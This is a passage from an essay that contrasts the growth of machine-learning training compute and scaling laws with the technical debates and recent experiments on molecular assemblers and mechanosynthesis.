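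The number of operations needed to train a language model, which learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), is easy to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about six operations per weight for every training token, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. Training therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would take a computer doing a hundred billion operations a second about 190,000 years.

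More arithmetic helps because it makes it possible to train more weights, use more text or both. A network with more weights can capture finer patterns, and more text gives the weights more to learn from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if the network is too small, extra text mostly repeats patterns it cannot fully represent, and if there is too little text, the extra weights stay poorly trained.

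### Chips made for games

The main ideas were old by the time they worked. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates backpropagation, the method of calculating all the slopes, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had used it to train convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Hooker attributes the delay of about three decades before wide acceptance largely to hardware. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles instructions one after another and fetches its data through a single channel to memory, so it is poorly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers.

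In the 1980s and 1990s, people tried to build better hardware for AI. Most of the specialised machines that went into operation suited programs made of logical rules, then the main approach to AI. The company that made the best-known one, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Chips designed for neural networks were promising but short-lived, because each new version needed custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Even in 2020, by Hooker's figures, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop.

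Gamers paid for the development of the chips that machine learning came to use. A video game has to compute the colour of a million or more pixels dozens of times a second, with much the same simple arithmetic for each pixel, so graphics processing units (GPUs) contain many small, fairly slow processors that work in parallel. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that this arithmetic is strikingly similar to that of a convolutional network. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey, credits the large, competitive games market with driving down GPU prices and reports that GPUs could speed up training fifty-fold or more.

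At first, researchers had to disguise their calculations as graphics to run them on GPUs. In 2006 the chip-maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs directly in a version of the common programming language C. By 2009 teams at Stanford and New York University had cut their neural-network experiments from weeks to days, according to *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025), from the computer-graphics association SIGGRAPH. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

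AlexNet was the result that persuaded the field. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of 60 million weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.3 million labelled examples and two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. The GTX 580 began as a gaming card, according to SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026). In that year's ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The design had some new features, but it was essentially a 1989 method with enough computing power and data. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve it further.

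Researchers in mechanosynthesis also started with an existing tool, the scanning tunnelling microscope. But almost nobody outside a laboratory buys one, so its makers have had no mass market pushing them to double its speed every few years, and CBN had to build its own. Chip-makers, by contrast, now design their most expensive products for neural networks, and AI companies pay for them.

### What ten times the compute buys

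AlexNet's results suggested that more compute would help, but not by how much. Kaplan and colleagues measured this for language models. They trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They then scored each model on text not used in training. At every point in that text, the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction.

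When they spent compute as efficiently as they could, the loss followed a simple formula over eight orders of magnitude:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is tokenized. Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5%. After the tenfold increase, its loss is 1.78 and that probability is nearly 17%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

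Large increases in computation produced only small drops in loss, but developers could predict those drops in advance. They could train a series of small models, fit a line to the results, and estimate roughly how well a model a hundred times more expensive would predict text before they bought the chips. The results also showed that scale mattered more than the details of a network's design. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth forty-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. And since some of the loss reflects real unpredictability in language, which no model can remove, a small drop in the total can be a large share of the part that a model can still improve.

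### Splitting the budget

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a tenfold increase in compute go toward a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of 2020–2022 had hundreds of billions of weights but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights. They fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

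L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The second term is the penalty for too few weights, and the third for too little text. Since C ≈ 6ND, raising N on a fixed compute budget means lowering D. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a 1% larger model and 1% more text would help equally. The two exponents came out close to each other, so N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives round values of about 0.35 for both exponents and a B about 2.85 times A, which make the best ratio 20 tokens per weight at any budget. With these values, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E.

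Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled the step size, which usually shrinks during training. They used one schedule length for all their runs. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends there, so their results understated how well models do with shorter training, and this skewed their estimate towards larger models.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Its average score in early 2022 exceeded the 63.4% that a panel of skilled forecasters had expected for June 2023.

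| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs to compare at full scale, and their data hinted that the best model size grows a little more slowly than the formula implies. Later developers have not kept strictly to 20 tokens per weight. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) mentions work in which models trained on better text needed fewer. Developers deliberately train many recent models on far more than 20, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The cost of answering a question rises with the number of weights, so a company with many users would rather train a small model on extra text than run a large one.

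### What the curves leave out

Neither formula predicts what a model will be able to do. Loss measures how well the model predicts text, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions lie behind it. They also had no solid theory of why the laws hold.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its own equations would eventually fail. Its recipe added training text so slowly that, at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, the equations would predict a lower loss than that much text could support. Developers got past that point by training on much more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, several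 hundred times the predicted failure point.

Since 2024 developers have added two methods to the recipe. The first is reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes many attempts at problems with answers a program can check, such as sums or code, and training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The second is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out pages of working before it replies, so that users as well as developers use compute to get a better answer. The first widely available reasoning models were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best models have since then gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason in this way.

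Reinforcement learning with longer reasoning fits the scaling story in one respect, because more compute for it produces better models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, says that many researchers had expected something like it, and that it worked only once models were large enough. But nobody could have predicted from the 2020 or 2022 scaling curves when it would arrive or how large its effect would be.

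### Where the growth came from

In September 2010 a language model from Johns Hopkins University took about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. Grok 4 took ten billion times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010. Its latest estimate for leading language models since 2020 is fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. For comparison, it gives peak growth rates of twofold a year for mobile phones in the 1980s and 3.3-fold for genome sequencing around 2010.

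A developer can increase compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or training for longer. Epoch AI has measured each separately. The shares below come from comparing the logarithms of the growth rates.

| What grew | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | About 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53× | About 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | About 27% |

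The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same kind of models, because records for many models lack one of the figures. The first two rows essentially reflect spending, since using more chips for more months costs more, and together they account for nearly three quarters of the growth. *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. These multiply to about 5.2, with spending also accounting for roughly three quarters of the growth. So the chip industry's progress, on which Vinge and Kurzweil based their forecasts, explains only about a quarter of the recent rise.

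One of these sources, longer training runs, will soon run out. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

### Compute or algorithms

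*AI in 2030* argues that compute is the main driver of AI progress and that the most important new algorithms were those that let developers use more of it. It cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* holds that over seventy years, general methods that exploit computation beat all others by a large margin.

Others give algorithms equal credit, and Chinchilla is good evidence for their view. It used the same compute as Gopher and was better only because its developers divided that compute differently between model size and training data. With the round values above, a model that split its compute as Gopher did would need about 2.4 times as much to reach Chinchilla's loss. That saving equals about half a year of compute growth at the current rate, and DeepMind achieved it with 400 small training runs and one large one. Reinforcement learning on reasoning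 was a larger algorithmic gain. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, lists advances in algorithms among the causes of the deep learning breakthrough and suggests adding good free software, which saved each group from writing its own.

Hooker's history makes it hard to divide the credit between algorithms and compute, because which algorithms looked good depended on the hardware that happened to exist. Neural networks went mostly unused for two decades for lack of computing power, and gaming GPUs were in home computers for years before anyone trained AlexNet on two of them. On this evidence, algorithms seem to have been as necessary as compute, but compute was the part that a company could order in advance, knowing roughly what it would get.

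### Where capability stands in late 2026

*AI in 2030* gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought no progress. A little over a year later, AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. Image generation has improved as fast. American adults can pick out AI-generated images from recent models only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

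Ordinary office work is proving harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, are at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That month Epoch AI gave them and four other models real tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can therefore lead on nearly every measured task and still fall short at a job, which usually involves things nobody has turned into a test.

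### What could stop the trend

In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models of 2025. It saw no single compelling reason why this growth should fail to happen, but identified four possible obstacles.

Electricity is the most visible limit on further scaling. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt each, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the capacity of the largest site doubling every ten months. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. In a 2024 study reported by The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run, and a network of sites 2 to 45 gigawatts. If the current doubling continued, the largest site would pass 5 gigawatts around the end of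 2028, so later runs would probably have to be spread over several sites. That is possible, but delays in passing data between chips also limit how fast a run can go.

Chips are a tighter constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute has grown. Training compute can keep growing faster for a while because a single leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity in 2025, so its share could rise forty-fold. The companies that train the leading models are also taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years,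 and after that they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Shortages have already appeared, and GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The Decoder names two manufacturing bottlenecks, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and the fast memory that sits beside the chips.

Training text is scarcer than it was in 2020, but the shortage probably won't stop scaling. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply that a model with a trillion weights needs about 21 trillion tokens for the best split of training compute between model size and data. Epoch AI thinks good human-written text might run out by 2030. Developers can add images, sound and video. They can also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own checked attempts and so uses compute to generate some of the missing data. It is much less clear how far this will work for subjects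 in which no program can check the answer.

Money may prove the hardest limit. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter the five largest American builders would be investing more than their businesses bring in. Investors have kept lending and buying shares, and in August Epoch AI judged from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But once the leading companies have taken over most of the world's AI compute, increasing their compute fourfold a year would require the industry's investment to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has by then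 begun to speed up the growth of the whole economy.

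## Do physics and chemistry rule out molecular assemblers?

The simplest explanation for why molecular nanotechnology stalled while machine learning scaled would be that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. Some eminent scientists have thought so. The best known was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He had become interested in nanotechnology by reading *Engines of Creation*, and when Wired published five predictions in 1995 of when the first assembler would be built, his was the earliest. In 2001 he argued in Scientific American that nobody could ever build one.

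### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley pictured an assembler as a robot whose fingers move atoms one at a time. As a bond forms, the atoms around it shift too, so he thought the robot would need a finger for each of them. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the number at about ten. Fingers are made of atoms, so ten fingers won't fit into a space a nanometre across. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that an atom reactive enough to bond to the product would also bond to the finger, which could not release it.

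Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), in Chemical & Engineering News, contains the letter, Smalley's reply and one more letter from each man. Drexler had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. A ribosome likewise brings an amino acid to the end of a growing chain without gripping each of the amino acid's atoms.

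Smalley took this as agreement that fingers would fail, and moved to a better objection. Two molecules that meet can often react in several ways, and the outcome depends on the path all their atoms follow. A robot arm controls only a few of the directions in which those atoms can move. Pushing molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler proposed changing the position, the reactants or the groups next to them, or choosing a different product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of combinations would work.

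CBN's experiments support Drexler on fat and sticky fingers. Its tool molecule holds a stub of two carbon atoms by a single bond, and nothing else needs to grip the stub. Whether the tool releases it depends on which of two bonds breaks first, which chemists can influence by design. On bare silicon, however, Smalley's warning was nearly right, because the carbon stayed on the surface in only about half of the attempts. As Drexler had recommended, CBN then prepared the site beforehand in one set of experiments and redesigned the tool in another, and both changes made the reactions far more reliable. Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers have become "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", which is fair for these reactions.

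The list is still short, though. Experimenters can mechanically remove a hydrogen atom from silicon or put one back, place a pair of carbon atoms, add a second pair to the first, and remove a silicon atom. They can also swap a few kinds of atom between a tip and a surface. Smalley predicted that the list would stay short, but researchers have done so little work on the problem in two decades that we can't tell whether he was right.

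### Chemistry without water

Smalley's other argument started from Drexler's comparison with enzymes. He argued that an assembler that used enzymes would need water and could not make anything that water destroys. Cells make wood and bone but not steel, copper or crystals of silicon. An assembler that worked without water would depend, he argued, on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". In a cell, proteins fold largely because their oily parts cluster away from water, and water surrounds and stabilizes electrically charged atoms during reactions.

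Drexler replied that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. He had used enzymes as proof that well-positioned molecules react precisely, but Smalley had read them as part of the design. Conveyors and arms would bring the reactants together in a vacuum, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would imitate the useful effects of a solvent. An arm that holds two molecules in line makes them collide in the right position more than a trillion times a second. He expected each device to carry out a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches.

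By then there was already evidence that a liquid wasn't needed. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with an STM tip and bonded it to an iron atom at 13 kelvin. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that in 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Both groups relied on electric current as well as position. CBN's reactions also take place in a vacuum, but no current flows when the surfaces meet. One of these reactions removes atoms from a silicon crystal one at a time.

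Smalley asked whether enzyme-like chemistry "of arbitrary complexity" could work with only dry surfaces and a vacuum. Precise dry chemistry exists, but its most complex product so far is a chain of four carbon atoms. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate but lost the funding.

### How much an arm trembles

Heat makes every part of a machine vibrate, and at this scale the vibration can be as large as an atom. Drexler's estimate of the resulting error, in *Nanosystems*, treats the arm that holds a tool as a spring. Pushing its tip sideways by a distance *x* takes an energy of ½*kx*², where *k* is the stiffness, the force needed for each unit of distance. At a temperature *T*, heat supplies an average energy of ½*k*_B*T* in each direction, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical error, σ:

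σ = √(*k*_B*T* / *k*)

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, *k*_B*T* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is the square root of 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres, or 0.02 nanometres. That is about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

The errors follow a bell curve, so the same formula gives how often the tip would be closer to the wrong atom. The table assumes a row of target atoms 0.25 nanometres apart, roughly the spacing of hydrogen atoms on one face of diamond.

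| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Temperature | Typical error | Chance of being nearer to a wrong atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 300 K | 0.5 nm | About 80% |
| 1 | 300 K | 0.064 nm | 5% |
| 1 | 77 K | 0.033 nm | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | 300 K | 0.020 nm | Less than 1 in a billion |

The stiffness in the first row is roughly what would produce the wobble seen in the DNA hinge built in Munich. Raising stiffness from 1 to 10 takes the error rate from hopeless to negligible. A rod's resistance to bending grows with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the cube of its length. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick has a stiffness of about 120. Protein is some 300 times softer, and a protein rod of the same size would point at the wrong atom about a quarter of the time. This is why Drexler wanted to replace his protein machines with something like diamond.

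In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), the physicist Richard Jones accepted this calculation and agreed that the error could be smaller than an atom, but he doubted that this was enough. Simulations pin the moving parts to fixed points, whereas in a real machine the supports would wobble too. Springs joined end to end have a combined stiffness *k* given by 1/*k* = 1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂, so if the diamond rod sits on a mounting with a stiffness of 1, the whole arm has a stiffness of just under 1. Every joint, bearing and support between the tool and the workpiece therefore has to be stiff.

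CBN avoids most of the vibration by working in the cold. At 4 kelvin the typical error is nearly nine times smaller than at room temperature, so even a fairly soft tool should almost never stray to the next atom. Yet in 9 of the 351 carbon placements that Cowie and colleagues counted, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface instead. They suggest that the tool may have flexed sideways, the hydrogen may have tunnelled across (a quantum effect that lets light atoms cross an energy barrier), or the aim may have been imperfect. The formula leaves out all three. In particular, it omits the attraction between tool and surface, which can pull a flexible tool off target at any temperature.

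### What cells do with the trembling

In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World), Jones wrote that Drexler's most compelling argument comes from cell biology. Cells are full of sophisticated machines a few nanometres across, so such machines must be possible. But at a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, Jones argued that cells are poor evidence for Drexler's particular designs because they work on different principles (transcribed in Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005, *Nanotechnology*).

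A pump or a crane follows Newton's law, *F* = *ma*. If something pushes a part, it speeds up, and it keeps moving after the push ends. In water, a molecule behaves more like this:

γ*v* = *F* + random kicks

Here *v* is the molecule's speed and γ measures the drag of the water. The molecule stops almost as soon as the push does, and constant collisions with water molecules move it about at random, which is called Brownian motion. Nanoscale surfaces also attract each other strongly, so parts that touch tend to stick.

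Drexler treats random motion and stickiness as problems and uses stiff materials and a vacuum to suppress them. Cells use both. Their proteins carry patches that stick only to the right partner, and random collisions bring the partners together. Collisions also make the proteins in a muscle change shape, which is how the muscle pulls. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, converts energy with an efficiency above 95%. Jones expected advanced nanotechnology to borrow these methods and said a working nanobot would look something like a bacterium.

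John Storrs Hall, of the nanotechnology software company Nanorex, drew the opposite lesson from ATP synthase. Evolution produced rotating machinery only at the nanoscale, he argued, which suggests that the scale suits it. Cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but ATP synthase has a rotating shaft driven by an electric motor, and bacteria have propellers. Hall also showed a simulated gear that transmitted over 90% of its power, although its shafts were springy enough to vibrate. David Forrest, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, replied to the point about water with a design for a rotor with pockets that fit only one kind of molecule. The rotor would pick those molecules out of a liquid and carry them into a sealed interior, where machinery would control all movement except thermal vibration.

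ATP synthase shows that rotating parts can work at this scale, but its parts are flexible and work in water, so it can't settle the argument between Hall and Jones. CBN's results don't settle it either, because CBN works in almost exactly the conditions Jones excluded. He limited his claim to watery surroundings at about 300 kelvin and said that a vacuum at 3 kelvin would impose different constraints.

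Jones's case is about which route will work, and the record since 2005 mostly favours him. The motors and DNA structures that chemists have built draw much more on cell biology than on mechanical engineering. In Soft Machines, Jones adds that the closest thing to a medical nanobot is the particle that carries messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. That particle works by self-assembly and by responding to its surroundings. But the record also reflects where chemists chose to work, and very few tried the mechanical route.

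### Six practical challenges

Vibration was one of the six challenges that Jones published in 2005, phrased as research questions. He told a reader that they were what he would write if asked to referee a $50 million proposal. He said he would reject the proposal but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

Jones also doubted that the parts would keep their shape. Designers of molecular gears had assumed that a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly stretched. But real surfaces often rearrange themselves, or "reconstruct", to lower their energy, and a gear a few nanometres wide is nearly all surface. Some small diamond particles, for example, form an outer layer that resembles graphite. Jones asked for quantum-mechanical calculations on specific parts. CBN's experiments have since shown this kind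 of rearrangement on silicon. When Blue and colleagues removed one atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously paired up across the gap. A single missing atom left the surface flickering between several arrangements, even at 4 kelvin. But removing both atoms of a pair left a stable hole, and the carbon that Cowie and colleagues put on hydrogen-covered silicon stayed unchanged for days to weeks. Designers therefore have to check each structure.

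Jones's third challenge was friction. Drexler's supporters expected very little of it, because perfect diamond surfaces slide easily. Jones agreed that diamond has low friction, but pointed to a 1992 simulation that gave much higher values than *Nanosystems* did. Moving parts lose energy as heat whenever their bonds stretch too far to behave like ideal springs, and the size of these losses matters because the machines would run at such high power. *Nanosystems* proposes motors that convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, which is a gigawatt per cubic centimetre, and a cooling system that removes about 10⁵ watts of heat per cubic centimetre. If motors filled the space and ran at full power, the cooling would be sufficient only if they lost less than 0.01% of that power as heat. A real design would space the motors out, but it would have to give up some of the promised power.

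The motor was the next difficulty. Drexler had sketched one that works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, with electric charge driving a rotor. To keep metal contacts from sticking together, the charge would cross a small gap by tunnelling, the effect an STM uses. Tunnelling current changes tenfold for each tenth of a nanometre change in the gap, so a vibration of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by a factor of about 1.6. Jones wanted someone to work out the design atom by atom.

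His fifth challenge was maintaining a vacuum. A reactive tool will bond to almost any stray molecule that touches it. At ordinary air pressure, enough gas molecules hit a surface every few nanoseconds to cover it. In the vacuum that surface scientists use, this takes hours, and the cold walls of CBN's microscope also trap stray gas. A nanofactory would have to take in raw materials and let out products without losing its vacuum. Jones pointed out that the pumps cells use to select particular molecules are flexible and let some of the wrong ones through. He asked for a rigid valve that would admit a chosen molecule and keep out all oxygen and water. CBN's experiments don't test this, because they take place in a sealed chamber and the product stays there.

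Finally, Jones saw no way to get from today's tools to Drexler's machines. Drexler wanted to begin with soft machines in water and move to hard ones in a vacuum, but the two environments are incompatible. Freitas preferred to start directly with scanning probes, and Jones urged supporters to work with experimenters who used them. This is the only challenge on which there has been clear progress, because CBN has made the first few steps of the scanning-probe route work.

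When Jones made similar criticisms in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called several of them "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Their Nanofactory Collaboration had kept a list of such problems since 2001 and added the critics' objections to it. Jones had not claimed to have a proof of impossibility, so the two sides disagreed about how much work the challenges would take. Jones wrote recently that he doesn't think there has been much progress on them since 2005.

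### The missing machine language

Philip Moriarty, who later led the diamond experiments at Nottingham, concentrated on the reactions themselves. In 2005 Soft Machines published 56 pages of his letters to and from Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* The letters began with Freitas's plan for making the first diamond-building tool, which was to grow a diamond crystal on top of a tool molecule, so that the crystal became a handle with the molecule at its point. Moriarty objected that nobody had grown a crystal in the necessary upside-down pyramid shape. The alternative was to press a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and hope that it stuck. Freitas himself called the resulting tool inferior, because this method gives poor control over the molecule's position and angle. CBN later avoided the problem by using molecules that stand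 on their own legs and need no handle.

Moriarty's second example was a drawing in *Nanosystems* of two tools removing a hard-to-detach hydrogen atom together. One tool weakens the bond from the side and the other takes the atom from above, with their points a few tenths of a nanometre apart. Moriarty calculated that even tips with a radius of one nanometre, much sharper than most, would get in each other's way. Drexler's answer to Smalley doesn't cover this version of the fat fingers problem, because the problem here is with whole tools. The programmer Hal Finney replied that present-day tips were irrelevant because the drawing showed a mature technology. On that view, a critic would have to show that no slim enough tool could ever exist. That is a reasonable defence of the drawing, but it makes the claim very hard to test. CBN uses one tool at a time against a flat surface, so its results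 don't bear on the question.

In *Nanotechnology*, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules an "inspiring yet demonstrably valid concept", but wrote that *Nanosystems* lacked the "low-level machine language", meaning the exact reactions for a particular material. In Soft Machines, Jones gave an example of such a routine, which strips the hydrogen from a point on the surface, fetches a building block, moves it to that point, bonds it there, and covers the area with hydrogen again. Moriarty also set a strict test for the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, the mechanical removal of one hydrogen atom. Removing it with electricity didn't count, and the tool had to have a known structure, chosen in advance.

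CBN met that standard in 2025 using the type of carbon stub that Drexler and Merkle had proposed, although it took the hydrogen from silicon rather than diamond. In its carbon experiments, CBN now carries out most of Jones's routine. Moriarty had also warned that one successful cycle would not "open the flood gates", because *Nanosystems* gave no strategy for getting from the first hard-material stage to the next. CBN has done many cycles, but this objection still stands.

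He disagreed most strongly about the range of materials assemblers could make. He argued that reactions like these would work only for a few carefully chosen materials, so the claim that assemblers could make virtually anything was "fundamentally flawed". In an interview reported by IEEE Spectrum, he praised Drexler's choice of hydrogen-covered diamond as careful and clever, but he couldn't see why anyone thought the method would extend to most of the periodic table. Jones, in Soft Machines, described the usual reply as "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". Each replacement narrows the range, whereas the promise had been a machine that could build almost any arrangement of atoms.

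Drexler told Moriarty that the "universal assembler" was a straw man, but Moriarty pointed out that *Engines of Creation* has a section with that title. The section promised tools that would use almost any reactive molecule known to chemists, though the book also says that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), Drexler later disowned the universal machine and described factories that use common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, could not tell how far this narrower account still differed from Moriarty's view. The experiments favour Moriarty on this point. CBN's first tool behaved very differently on bare and on hydrogen-covered silicon, so even two versions of the same surface need different recipes.

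### An official verdict

In 2003 the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. The council's committee reported in 2006 that self-assembly was already good enough for simple materials and devices. It is unsuitable for complex ones because it cannot correct errors, and each extra part adds to the chance of a mistake. The same limit applies to any process that cannot correct errors. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, as CBN's first carbon placement does, only about 1 run in 1,400 gets through a hundred steps without an error.

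The National Research Council committee then considered machines that would position molecules, as Drexler had proposed. To make large objects, these would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged that Drexler had given technical arguments for all three, based on accepted science, and it did not identify a mistake in them. But it had found no experiments that could confirm them, and concluded that the reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which became a working technology half a century later, and to studies of space elevators, which still have not been built. It recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to demonstrations.

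Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, when it said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, the Society's report gave the subject two pages and relied mainly on the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, one paper from Drexler's side, and the opinion of George Whitesides. Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2015, including critics, thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle.

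The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide error rates for a handful of reactions, the first of the quantities that the committee could not predict. Nobody has demonstrated a speed near Drexler's million reactions a second or measured the energy efficiency of a complete cycle. CBN's molecules do the chemistry, but a laboratory microscope does the positioning, so the experiments do not test whether the gears, motors and arms in *Nanosystems* would work.

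## Why is building atom by atom so hard to speed up?

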